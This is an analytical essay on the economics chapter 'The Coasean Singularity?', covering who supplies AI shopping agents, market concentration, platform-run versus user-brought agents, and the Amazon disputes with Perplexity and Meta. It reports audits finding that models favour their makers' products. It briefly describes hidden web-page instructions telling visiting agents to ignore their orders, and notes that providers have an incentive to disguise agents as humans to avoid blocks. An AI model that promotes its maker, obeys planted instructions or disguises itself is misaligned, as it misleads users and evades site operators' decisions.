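# The supply of AI agents and provider incentives in "The Coasean Singularity?"

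## The paper and the terms it uses

*The Coasean Singularity? Demand, Supply, and Market Design with AI Agents* is an economics chapter about what happens to markets when people and firms can use software to search, bargain and buy for them. Its authors are Peyman Shahidi and Benjamin Manning of MIT, Gili Rusak of Harvard, Andrey Fradkin of Boston University and John Horton of MIT. The chapter uses "AI agent" to mean software that perceives, reasons and acts in digital environments to achieve goals on someone's behalf. It covers the demand for such agents, their design and supply, their effects on existing markets, the new kinds of market they might make possible, and regulation. The short section on supply discusses the firms that build agents, how they might charge, and the terms on which consumers get to use the product. Its claims are mostly predictions, supported by informal reasoning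 without a formal model or original data.

The conference draft of "The Coasean Singularity?" is dated 16 September 2025. Horton presented it on the second day of a workshop on the economics of transformative AI, which the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, held at Stanford on 18 and 19 September. A revised version came out that November as NBER Working Paper 34468. The paper is now chapter 6 of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a volume of sixteen studies that Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2026) edited for the University of Chicago Press. The book is dated 2026, but NBER's suggested citation for the chapter still uses 2025, and in August 2026 Horton's own page on the chapter still listed it as forthcoming. David Rothschild wrote a comment that accompanies the chapter. The five authors cite his work on agents and thank him for his feedback,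 so he is not a detached reader.

All five authors contributed equally, and Fradkin and Horton follow a convention of ordering by seniority. "Shahidi and colleagues" is therefore only shorthand and doesn't imply that Shahidi contributed more than the others.

The chapter also discloses, as the September draft did not, that Fradkin, one of the five authors, works for Amazon and that the views are the authors' own, not the company's. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's profile *Andrey Fradkin*, he is on leave from Boston University to work on the economics of AI at Amazon. The disclosure matters because the supply section compares agents run by marketplaces with agents run by outside firms, and Amazon, one of the chapter's examples of a marketplace, has a large stake in the answer. The text shows no obvious bias towards Amazon. It lists steering and lock-in among the drawbacks of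 marketplace-run agents, and Fradkin had earlier co-written a study of self-preferencing in Amazon's search rankings, listed on Boston University's page *Andrey Fradkin*.

### Transaction costs and the boundary of the firm

The title alludes to the economist Ronald Coase, who asked in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) why firms exist. If prices coordinate production, people could in principle do everything by contracting with one another, yet prices mostly do not coordinate production inside a firm. Coase gives the example of a workman who moves from one department to another because someone orders him to, not because the pay there has risen.

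Coase argued that firms exist because using the market has costs. A buyer has to find out the relevant prices, and the parties have to negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. Long contracts reduce this repetition, but the buyer of a service often cannot know in advance exactly what he will want done. A firm avoids some of these costs by replacing many contracts with one, under which an employee accepts the employer's direction within agreed limits. On this account, a firm grows or shrinks as it moves transactions in-house or back to the market.

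Economists now call such costs "transaction costs". Shahidi and colleagues list learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance, and note that the expense is often human labour. Agents could do much of this work at very low marginal cost, meaning the cost of handling one more transaction. They therefore expect significant shifts in what firms make for themselves and what they buy. In the conference draft, they write that such shifts "may" follow if agents do these jobs well and cheaply. In the chapter, they write that the shifts "will" follow once agents can, but the passage includes no new evidence for the stronger claim.

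The paper also doesn't commit to a direction, and there is good reason for caution. The outcome depends on the cost of using the market relative to the cost of organising the same work inside the firm. Suppose a retailer can either employ a photographer or hire a freelancer for each shoot, and the photographs cost the same either way. To use invented figures, finding and contracting with a freelancer costs $100 a shoot, while managing an employee costs $80, so the retailer employs a photographer. If agents cut the contracting cost to $30 and leave the management cost unchanged, the retailer switches to freelancers. If agents also cut the management cost to $20, the retailer keeps its employee.

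Alex Imas defends that last possibility. Describing a Google DeepMind paper that he wrote with Andrew Koh and Shane Legg, he argues that AI past a certain threshold could "break the Coasian ceiling on firm size". He stresses coordination, or how well agents work together within an organisation, which would make a very large firm manageable. He also notes that the broader economy has so far changed remarkably little despite exponential gains in what agents can do. Cheap agents could therefore plausibly move work across the boundary of the firm, but it is unclear which way most of it will go.

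Coase also wrote that specialists who sell information about prices can reduce the cost of discovering them but not eliminate it. An AI agent is roughly this kind of specialist. Its user still has to choose it, accept its terms and judge its advice, and these are transaction costs too. How much agents reduce total transaction costs depends partly on how much checking they need, which in turn depends on whose interests they serve.

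### Buying a gas grill

People rarely want an agent for its own sake. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of buying a gas grill. Hardly anyone enjoys watching software compile a list of grill prices, but shoppers use the agent because they want a suitable grill. Economists call this derived demand, meaning that demand for one thing comes from demand for another.

The workshop slides by Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) break a purchase into tasks. The shopper forms preferences, gathers information about the products, draws up a set of candidates and predicts which would suit. The shopper then compares prices, agrees terms, arranges payment and delivery, and deals with any return or dispute. For each task, the shopper can ask whether an AI could do it, give the instruction ("Buy me a grill") and check the result. If the result isn't acceptable, the task needs another attempt. The slides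 also include a counterexample, an essay by the novelist Kurt Vonnegut about going out to buy envelopes, in which he enjoys the errand itself. The chapter's claim is therefore about what people "generally" want.

A shopper may delegate to an agent for two reasons. He may expect a better decision than he would reach alone, because he lacks information or the patience to use it. Or he may accept a decision that is no better, and possibly worse, because delegating saves so much effort. Roughly, delegation is worthwhile when the improvement in the purchase plus the value of the effort saved exceeds the value of the money and time he spends on the agent, including time spent checking it.

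This second motive makes the provider's incentives harder to police. A shopper who has knowingly traded some quality for convenience cannot easily tell whether a mediocre choice was honest or earned somebody a commission. Checking would help, but it takes the effort that delegation was meant to save. Horton and colleagues expect the big efficiency gains to come from chaining several tasks without human approval in between, which would give the shopper fewer chances to notice a problem.

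### The parties to a transaction

The grill purchase involves several parties that people often group together as "the AI". The agent is the software that searches for the grill and buys it. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents from older software by their ability to decide on intermediate steps. A search engine for academic papers retrieves articles and leaves the reasoning to the user. Google's Deep Research, their main example of an agent, takes an instruction in ordinary language, searches repeatedly, evaluates what it finds and assembles a report without a person supervising each step.

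The principal is the person, business or platform that the agent acts for. The chapter's definition covers anyone who deploys an agent, so a shop that puts a sales assistant on its website is a principal, as is a shopper who uses an agent. Rothschild, in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, distinguishes between consumers with assistant agents, businesses with service agents, and platforms with their own agents.

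A platform is the marketplace or service where the transaction takes place, such as Amazon or Expedia. The provider is the firm that builds or operates the agent and offers it to users. Most agents run on a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data that can serve as the base for many products. Some providers train their own and others build on someone else's. The authors avoid the more familiar term "large language model" because they expect the leading designs and their names to change. They also exclude artificial superintelligence from their analysis.

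One company can fill several of these roles at once. A marketplace that offers shoppers its own assistant is the platform, the provider and, by the chapter's definition, the principal, even though the shopper types the instructions. Rothschild thinks the incentives of chatbots on business websites lie with the business and "not the consumer they purport to represent". It therefore matters who deployed an agent as well as who is using it.

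### Alignment and the firm behind the software

Shahidi and colleagues treat alignment as the problem of learning what the principal wants and ensuring that the agent honours it. This defines alignment relative to a principal, so an agent that faithfully helps a seller overcharge would count as aligned with the seller. Alignment in this sense does not guarantee good results for anyone else.

Most of the discussion concerns how an agent learns its principal's preferences. The principal may be unable to state them fully or consistently. For example, no one would rank every title on Netflix. Even if the principal states them well enough, the agent may misread them or fill in a missing detail with something false. The difficulty grows with the number of things the principal cares about. Someone selling a house mainly weighs price against speed, while someone buying one may care about the commute,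 schools, light, layout, age and resale value, and small errors in reporting such preferences can compound. The conference draft also predicts that as models improve, misreading should account for less of the error, while the principal's own uncertainty may persist.

Rothschild thinks critics often judge agents too harshly on this point. They compare an agent with a nearly omniscient ideal rather than with the person or human-run service it would replace. People's preferences are often vague or still forming, and an agent may do more good by helping someone work them out than by guessing them precisely. He does want agents that complete transactions to be judged more strictly than those that only present options, because their misunderstandings cost money. That seems right, though comparing agents with humans does not settle every question about bias, since a shopper may do better with a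 slightly biased agent than with none and still have a fair complaint about the bias.

The other half of alignment, honouring known preferences, includes the principal-agent problem. A principal delegates a task to an agent who has their own interests and whose work the principal cannot fully observe. For example, a house seller wants the best price, but the estate agent who must work an extra week to get it receives only a small share of the increase, and so may shirk. The usual remedy is a contract that ties the agent's reward to results, so that the agent benefits from doing what the principal wants. Shahidi and colleagues describe the principal-agent problem as the special case of alignment in which preferences are already known and the remaining task is to design contracts or incentives.

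The principal-agent problem applies awkwardly to software. In its discussion of pricing, "The Coasean Singularity?" observes that AI agents, unlike human ones, get no utility from money. The conference draft was more careful, noting that a developer can program an agent to pursue monetary payoffs as a means to something else. Either way, a commission does not tempt a program as it tempts an estate agent, and a bonus gives it no reason to try harder. One might conclude that all that remains of the problem is the engineering task of getting the instructions right.

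That conclusion is premature because the firm that supplies the software does care about money. The provider trains or customises the agent, writes its standing instructions and influences which options it considers. If the provider earns more when shoppers buy a particular grill, it can build that preference into the product. The agent will then act on the provider's conflict of interest despite having no self-interest of its own. This argument is an inference from the chapter's premises. "The Coasean Singularity?" does not spell it out, but it does warn that platforms may steer users through the agents they provide, and that concentrated markets may leave consumers with agents "biased toward platform interests". Horton and colleagues give an everyday example in which a shop's agent remarks that the customer looks thirsty and offers to add a six-pack of Coke to the cart.

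If the inference holds, paying the software by results achieves nothing unless the payment changes the provider's incentives, so a remedy has to work through the provider's revenue, its contracts and the rules it works under. A provider's design choice can also affect every user of the same product, whereas an estate agent who cuts corners harms his own clients. However, a provider whose agent keeps choosing poor grills risks losing customers, and Shahidi and colleagues note that worries about alignment may reduce demand for platform-supplied agents. How much this restrains providers depends on whether users can detect the bias and switch to another agent.

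The chapter's supply section describes these firms from two perspectives, production and the consumer's experience. In production, firms use foundation models to create agents and decide how to price them. The consumer's experience depends on who controls the agent during a transaction and how specialised the agent is.

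## Who builds AI agents and how concentrated the supply may be

Shahidi and colleagues divide the firms that supply agents by where their models come from. Anthropic and OpenAI train their own foundation models. Harvey adapts models trained by other companies to make agents for legal work, and Decagon and Sierra do the same for customer service. Training a model is a large fixed cost that doesn't depend on the number of users, while running an agent is mostly a variable cost that rises with use.

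### Training a model or renting one

A hypothetical example shows why the difference matters. Suppose training an agent costs $1 billion and running it costs $5 per user. With 10 million users, the average cost per user is $105, of which $100 is for training. With 100 million users, it is $15. A rival that rents a comparable model for $20 per user, running costs included, has much lower costs at 10 million users but higher costs at 100 million. The two cost the same at about 67 million users, when training comes to $15 per user.

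Owning a model therefore suits firms that already have a large audience. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* applies the same reasoning to AI investment generally, arguing that upfront costs are so high that firms may struggle to break even without very wide deployment. The break-even point also depends on the rental price. If competition among model makers cut that price from $20 to $8, a firm would need about 333 million users before training its own model paid off.

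Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether successful agent providers will have to own their models. Providers might need to because of economies of scale or scope, where scope means the savings or improvements that come from doing two related things in one firm. For example, a company that makes both the model and the agent could train the model on its agent's mistakes. If ownership proves essential, Shahidi and colleagues expect agent supply to be about as concentrated as model supply. If outside firms keep their access to models, many more can compete, and they can still distinguish themselves through proprietary data, added capabilities and skill in using the model.

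The first half of that argument is plausible, though the supply of agents could end up more concentrated than the supply of models, since a firm with a good model may still make a poor agent. The assumption that a firm either trains a foundation model or rents one is weaker. Harvey, one of the chapter's examples, has since taken an approach between the two.

### Harvey's in-house model

Harvey had tried a custom legal model before but, according to Sacra, scrapped it after general-purpose models from Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic began to beat it on Harvey's own test of legal work. In August 2026, Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* introduced another custom model, based on Kimi K3 from the Chinese startup Moonshot. Kimi K3 is open-weight, so others can download the trained model and run it themselves. Harvey post-trained it, meaning it gave the finished model further training for particular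 tasks.

Tenet completed almost twice as many unseen tasks as the original Kimi K3 on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark and came second overall, gmagazine reports. On the contracts part of the benchmark, the gain over Kimi K3 was only 20%, though Harvey reports that Tenet had the best result of any model there. Harvey designed the benchmark, but Tenet also improved on two outside tests it had not been trained for. When it was announced, Tenet was a research preview and not yet ready for clients to deploy.

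OpenAI is one of Harvey's backers, and The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* describes Tenet as a replacement for OpenAI's models inside Harvey's product. If adapting an open model this way cost $20 million instead of $1 billion, and running it still cost $5 per user, it would become cheaper than the $20 rental at about 1.3 million users. Harvey would still depend on Moonshot for the licence and probably for the next base model.

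The case gives only partial support to the chapter's point about proprietary data. Harvey says it used no customer data, only synthetic data, public legal material and data from human experts. Thomson Reuters is a better example, since it is training open models on its own huge store of legal information. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Trains Open Source Models To Encode Law Firm Workflows* (2026) reports this and adds that the law firm Kirkland has been hiring specialists in AI computing infrastructure. Artificial Lawyer takes this as a strong hint that Kirkland will train models too. Harvey wants to help law firms build their own models, so some customers may eventually supply themselves.

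There is some evidence that building AI in-house can benefit firms more widely. MIT FutureTech's workshop summary, *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, describes a study of French firms by Flavio Calvino and Luca Fontanelli. The firms that develop AI themselves tend to be larger and newer than those that buy it, and they see a productivity gain despite the higher upfront cost. However, firms that choose to build may have been better placed to benefit anyway. Harvey's experience also does not show that Decagon or Sierra has done the same, or that building in-house would help as much in customer service as in legal work.

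Model makers now offer finished agents too. Shahidi and colleagues note in the conference draft that Google introduced Deep Research and that OpenAI and Anthropic quickly copied it. Anthropic also offers a coding agent, Claude Code. An independent agent company may therefore be buying its most important input, the model, from a direct competitor. That competitor could raise the price, keep its best model for itself or undercut the independent firm's product. Independents thus have a reason to keep an open model in reserve, even if they mostly use a closed one.

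### Concentration and switching among models

The chapter cites *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), a paper by one of its own authors, to support its claim that model supply is already concentrated. The paper uses public data from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers can reach hundreds of models, to track daily use from January to April 2025. It measures use in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The study is mainly about how customers respond to new models and does not calculate a measure of concentration, so it supports the claim only weakly.

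Fradkin found that developers took up improved models within weeks. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor fell, but use of rival companies' models did not obviously change. Two Google releases gained users without visible losses elsewhere. Fradkin concludes that customers see the models as different products, which would let a company keep some pricing power without always having the best model. But daily use of OpenRouter grew about fivefold over the period, so a rival whose use held steady still lost share.

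Fradkin also found that popular apps used several companies' models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most used in two coding apps, Cline and Roo Code, although it cost more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored lower on one coding benchmark (60.4% against 72.9%). Claude may have been better in ways the benchmark missed, or developers may have built their tools around it, but the data do not show which. The data also exclude people who use ChatGPT and similar products directly, which is a serious gap for studying consumer agents.

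*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to December 2025 and added data from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service. (Two of the four authors work for Microsoft and Fradkin works for Amazon. Both companies sell access to models.) This paper does measure concentration. On OpenRouter, the largest model maker usually had between 25% and 50% of use, and the second largest had between 15% and 30%. The lead kept changing, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each held it at some point in the year. None of the ten most used models in December had existed in February.

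The market looks more concentrated within particular uses than it does overall. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and four equal firms score 2,500. Programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000, and translation scored close to 8,000. The score for all uses together was much lower. This matters for agents because someone who needs a programming agent gains little from strong competition in role-play.

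Seventy-five companies on OpenRouter made open models, while only ten made closed ones, which are available only on the maker's terms. The number of closed-model makers had not risen since April. Many hosting firms can serve the same open model, and open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores. Even so, open models accounted for only about a quarter of use in December 2025. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, the investor Tunguz put their share at 69.1% in a later OpenRouter snapshot, but noted that they remain a fraction of AI use overall.

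If that trend holds beyond OpenRouter, the outcome feared in the chapter becomes less likely, because an agent provider could own a capable model without paying to train one from scratch. However, models are only an input to agents, so market shares for models cannot show how concentrated the supply of agents will be. In a 2026 journal version of the study, quoted by asator in *KI ist anders*, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis describe the applications built on models as still "in their infancy" outside a few industries.

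Customers seem to switch models less often than the rapid changes in leadership suggest. In the Azure data, more than half of firms used a single model in a given month, and most of those using several gave over 90% of their use to one. Demirer and colleagues interpret the remaining use as experimentation. Azure offered mainly OpenAI's models at the time, so the data would miss a firm's use of Claude elsewhere and overstate its reliance on one model. But MIT FutureTech also found, to its surprise, that older models keep many users on OpenRouter, where switching is very easy. Testing a replacement may be expensive, or an application may depend on how a particular model behaves.

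### Asking an agent which agent to use

Consumers face a similar problem, and the conference draft suggests that agents could help. People might use their current agent to interview new ones, test them and compare reviews. This would make switching easier, provided the current agent gives fair advice about its competitors.

Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, audited models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for bias towards their makers' products. They asked the models for recommendations in coding, mathematics, scientific reasoning, general knowledge and operational tasks, and recorded where each company's models ranked its own products and its competitors'. They then compared the rankings with benchmark results to separate deserved praise from promotion. All three companies' models favoured their makers' products, by 0.2 positions on average, and OpenAI's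 did so most.

An average of 0.2 positions is small, equivalent to a model moving its own company up one place in one of every five rankings. The effect on competition depends on where those moves happen, since going from second to first could win a customer, while going from sixth to fifth probably would not. Benchmarks are also an imperfect standard of fairness. Claude's popularity among programmers in Fradkin's data suggests that a product can deserve a higher place than its scores indicate. Still, quality that benchmarks miss probably doesn't explain why all three companies' models favored mainly their own products.

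The audit does not establish that any company intended the bias, which might come from training data. The bias may also depend on how people reach the model. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), which covers five studies and about 20,000 queries, found that four widely used models strongly associated positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives. The preference disappeared when the researchers used the models through the interfaces for software developers, where models often fail to identify themselves. Word association is very different from product advice, but an independent firm's agent may favour its model's maker less than the maker's own chatbot does.

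An incumbent's agent could weaken competition because it will be advising users when they consider leaving. A small bias repeated across millions of these conversations could protect a large provider, and few users would notice it. Independent tests and second opinions from a competitor's agent would help.

### Remedies for market power

Shahidi and colleagues are concerned that a few firms control the computing power, data and distribution needed for the most advanced models. Besides the bias towards platforms, they expect weaker competition to leave consumers with less choice and agents that are harder to customise and move between services. Concentration also makes a provider less likely to lose users over biased agents, because unhappy users have fewer alternatives.

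"The Coasean Singularity?" proposes that regulators ensure access to essential infrastructure, require interoperability (so that agents and services from different firms work together) and prevent exclusionary practices. Access would most help firms that depend on closed models. Interoperability would help users switch providers, especially if they could take their preferences and history with them. Rules against exclusion could apply to platforms that block rival agents. None of these measures would directly correct a biased recommendation, for which disclosure or outside auditing seems a better fit.

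"The Coasean Singularity?" also warns of regulatory capture, in which dominant firms shape the rules to protect themselves. This could happen through fixed compliance costs, for example. If a new rule cost every model maker $200 million, a firm with 100 million users would pay $2 per user, and a firm with 10 million would pay $20. A large company might support such a rule for that reason alone.

Regulators can limit this effect by exempting firms that only adapt models. The Next Web explains that under the European Union's AI Act, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a model provider's obligations only if the change is significant. The European Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of roughly a third of the computing power used for the original training. Tenet almost certainly falls below it, so Harvey avoids most of those obligations, but its European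 clients rely on documentation that starts with Moonshot in Beijing.

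## Agents the user brings and agents the platform supplies

Shahidi and colleagues classify consumers' agents by ownership and specialisation. Ownership means who has custody of the agent during a transaction. A shopper may bring an agent from outside or use one that the platform supplies, called a "bowling-shoe" agent in the paper after the shoes that bowling alleys lend to customers. Specialisation separates horizontal agents, which are generalists, from vertical agents, which specialise in one domain or workflow. Together the two distinctions give four kinds of agent.

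### Four agents shopping for one grill

Suppose a shopper with a small patio wants a gas grill for under $400. He could bring his own horizontal agent, such as a general-purpose assistant that runs on one of Anthropic's models. It can use what he said about the patio in an earlier conversation and compare Amazon's grills with Walmart's. However, it can get only the data each site makes available to outsiders, either on its pages or through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program request data from another. That includes the reviews but probably not how many buyers returned the grill. Neither marketplace controls the assistant's programming, though either could slow it down or give it worse access, and the firm that built it could still steer his choice.

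He could instead bring a vertical agent, such as one from an outside company specializing in outdoor cooking. It might notice that a grill made for natural gas will not run on his propane cylinder without a conversion kit. It too can visit competing shops, but it is of little use for booking a flight, and its developer has to keep up with every shop's rules and interfaces. As with the generalist, the developer, not the shops, has direct control over the agent's advice.

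A marketplace's own general assistant needs no setup. It can draw on a shopper's past orders, live stock levels and perhaps the return rates that outsiders cannot see. But if the shopper wants a grill, the assistant may never mention that a competitor sells the same one for $40 less. The marketplace controls both the assistant and the page around it, so it can use either to steer the shopper.

The last kind is a grill specialist that the marketplace runs and links directly to its delivery, assembly and warranty services. Shahidi and colleagues expect this agent to perform best on its own platform, but consider it the hardest to inspect and the most prone to steering and lock-in.

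The table's categories are not clear-cut. Shahidi and colleagues refer to "Walmart's vertical agent", although an assistant for all of Walmart would have to cover everything from grills to groceries. Whether an agent belongs to the platform also depends on where it is shopping, since Amazon's assistant would be an outside agent on Walmart's site. A more serious problem is that the table labels agents that people bring "user-controlled". The shopper chooses the agent and can take it elsewhere, but the provider designs it, and the audit by Dubash and Friedler gives reason to doubt that it serves only its user. Bringing an agent therefore protects a shopper from the platform's incentives better than from the provider's.

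### What the platform gains and gives up

When users bring their own agents, the platform doesn't have to pay for the computing and has less liability for the agents' bad choices. But it also learns less about how people shop, has fewer chances to improve the experience or promote profitable products, and has a harder time keeping customers.

The saving on liability depends on shoppers being responsible for what their agents buy. In their workshop slides, Shahidi and colleagues imagine a customer who objects that his agent made the purchases, not him. They predict that if this excuse worked, nobody would let people use agents.

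A platform that supplies its own agent pays for the computing and takes on more of the liability, but it sees how people use the agent and can steer its users. Customers who are wary of this may stay away. The slides give the example of a shopper who wonders whether he wants Walmart to know the most he would pay. If he tells the agent that he could stretch to $500 for the right grill, he reveals a limit he would normally hide from a seller.

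Supplying the agent also lets a platform limit competition among agents. If some shoppers bring much better negotiating agents than others, the rest may give up on the market. Shahidi and colleagues compare this danger to high-frequency trading, where ordinary investors may fear being outclassed by faster machines. Giving everyone the same agent avoids the problem but removes the pressure to build a better one.

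### Two forecasts

In their slides, Shahidi and colleagues predict that fear of manipulation will push people towards controlled environments and platform-supplied agents. They worry mainly about hidden instructions that tell a visiting agent to ignore its orders and recommend a particular burger, and about sellers who show software one price and charge another at checkout. Ordinary advertising concerns them less, because an agent looking for a burger will not end its search at the first restaurant that advertises the world's best. A platform can screen listings and expel sellers who hide instructions or misstate prices on its own site, whereas an agent that searches the web has to protect itself.

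Rothschild expects consumers to bring agents they control, which will deal directly with businesses' agents and APIs. Some agents now operate websites by reading the screen, filling in forms and simulating clicks. He calls that approach "unsustainable" for broad use because it is error-prone and many businesses are already restricting it. He also regards chatbots on businesses' own sites as a transitional stage.

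The disagreement is largely about whether shoppers can keep their own agents and still be safe from manipulation. With a direct connection to the seller, an assistant would not have to interpret a cluttered page, and it could receive a price that the seller has to honour. The seller could still lie about the product, such as how hot a grill gets. Rothschild accepts that an open web of agents needs ways to ensure quality, trust and safety, which closed platforms already provide to some extent.

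His forecast also depends on businesses cooperating. An agent that operates a screen can try to shop without the platform's consent, but an agent that connects directly needs that consent. Rothschild warns that platforms could preserve their market power by restricting communication between agents. The chapter also warns that platforms might make users go through an agent the platform chooses, and cites earlier work by Rothschild and his co-authors. Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity is an example of a provider going ahead without consent.

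### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains how the assistant works. When a shopper asks for a product on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of his browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. On the facts before the appeals court, only the shopper's browser communicated with Amazon's servers.

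Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to give Comet an identifying label (a user-agent string) that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon's own attempts to keep Comet out failed, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). On 4 November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

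On 9 March 2026 a federal district court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order while the case continues. The court found that an agent may break the law by entering a customer's account after the website has forbidden it, even with the customer's permission, as Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, put it on hold while it considered Perplexity's appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

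The Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction on 4 August. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access to a computer without authorisation, and the court read that word to mean a person. It held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", so it was the shopper who accessed Amazon's computers. The judges were also concerned that Amazon's reading could expose shoppers to criminal liability for using an AI browser. They added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

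The court ruled only that Amazon was unlikely to win on its computer-access claims, and it sent the case back for further proceedings. The decision does not establish a general right to shop by agent. McCarthy (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges limited their holding to "access" on the facts before them. They left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, such as tort. The outcome might also be worse for an agent whose provider's servers contact Amazon directly.

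On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case. The Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that was contradicted by evidence from its own servers. Evidence that those servers had contacted Amazon directly would undercut the factual basis of the August ruling. The new complaint also relies on contract law rather than hacking law.

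That change of strategy could work. The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through the terms it sets for users. Ropes & Gray point to an earlier dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, a company that collected data from public LinkedIn profiles. The Ninth Circuit held that collecting public data was not unauthorised access under the CFAA, but a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

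The reasoning that protects Perplexity may also put its customers at greater legal risk. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now pursue the users, since the court says they are the ones accessing the site. He worries that if websites put up more contractual barriers, people could incur serious liability without realising it. But he asks why the law should not support a site that has clearly refused agents, and notes that site operators need some power to exclude hostile visitors.

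### Muse and the limits of a court victory

A ruling that an agent may lawfully visit a website does not require the site to serve it. On 20 September 2026, ten days after the Ninth Circuit refused to reconsider, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. Shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating the store's conditions of use. Meta had declined Amazon's request to remove the store from Muse.

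Amazon argues that outside shopping apps should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. It compares them to food delivery apps, which deal with restaurants, and online travel agencies, which deal with airlines. According to Constantin, Amazon also complains that Meta never told it Muse would use the store, that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, and that it appears to capture and store customers' login details. Amazon also says that Muse scrapes account data and bypasses the personalised recommendations on its pages. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" because it uses them from secure storage.

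Some of these objections have little to do with Amazon's revenue. A retailer has good reason to worry about software that handles its customers' passwords, whoever makes it. The complaint about personalised pages does involve revenue, because Amazon also promotes products on those pages. In the Comet case, according to FindLaw, Perplexity says Amazon fears losing advertising exposure, while Amazon says the agent makes shopping worse for customers, and both claims could be true.

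Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, reports that Shopify, which supplies the software behind many other companies' online shops, welcomed Muse. Shopify makes money differently from Amazon. Amazon's financial filings list advertising as a separate source of revenue, alongside its own retail sales and the fees it charges outside sellers. Shopify's filings list subscriptions and services to merchants, chiefly payment processing. Shopify can therefore earn much the same from a sale whether a person or an agent completes it.

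An invented example shows how this could lead to opposite choices. Suppose a marketplace earns $3 on each order placed through its own pages, including $1 from advertising, but only $2 when an outside agent places the order. If it blocks agents, it earns $3 from each shopper who stays and nothing from those who leave, so blocking is more profitable if more than two-thirds stay. A company that earns $2 either way gains nothing by blocking and loses $2 whenever a shopper leaves.

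The share of shoppers who stay depends partly on what other shops do. If most large marketplaces block outside agents, an unhappy shopper has few other places to use one, so each marketplace that blocks them makes it less risky for the next to do the same. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents. Shopify has not always welcomed outside agents either. Shahidi and colleagues cite a July 2025 news report that it had set limits on agents visiting its merchants' sites.

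How well a block works depends on whether the platform can recognise the agent. In November 2025 Amazon added rules against two OpenAI programs that fetch web pages for ChatGPT and its search engine. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) cites an estimate by OpenAI's economists that these programs help answer about 50 million shopping queries a day. Platforms usually put such rules in a file called robots.txt, which automated visitors can ignore. If an agent does, the platform can limit the rate of requests, look for signs of automation or require a new login. An agent that works through the user's own browser is harder to distinguish from the user.

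This gives providers a perverse incentive to disguise their agents as people, since agents that identify themselves are easy to block and disguised ones may get through. Platforms then have to suspect more of their visitors, including human ones. Providers would more readily accept Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves if agents that complied were likely to be let in.

### Influencing an agent from outside

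A platform that admits an outside agent can still influence it. Shahidi and colleagues expect sophisticated agents to resist nudges and uninformative advertising, but they also expect platforms to redesign their pages to influence agents. An experiment they cite, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) by Allouah and colleagues, gives reason to expect such redesigns and some reason to doubt that agents will be so resistant.

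Allouah and colleagues built a mock online shop and had agents running on several companies' models buy products from it. They randomly varied each product's position on the page, price, ratings, reviews, "sponsored" label and platform endorsement. All the models favoured the top row, even though random placement meant that products there were no better, on average, than those further down. The models differed in which columns they preferred. They were less likely to choose products labelled as sponsored and more likely to choose those the platform endorsed.

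The models were less likely to choose products labelled as sponsored, which suggests that they recognised advertising and discounted it. Their preference for endorsed products is more useful to a platform, which could put its badge on whichever grill earns it the most. Favouring the top row can be reasonable, since real shops often put popular or suitable products first, but it leaves shoppers open to manipulation if a platform orders products for its own benefit.

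The experiment used models from 2025 that newer ones have since replaced, so its results are a poor guide to how strongly current agents respond to any of these cues. They do show that an agent the platform doesn't own can still depend on the platform for information. A shopper could reduce that dependence by having the agent collect offers from several sites, shuffle them and remove the badges before comparing them. This would not help if the platform had left the best grill out of its search results.

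### Should people have a right to send an agent?

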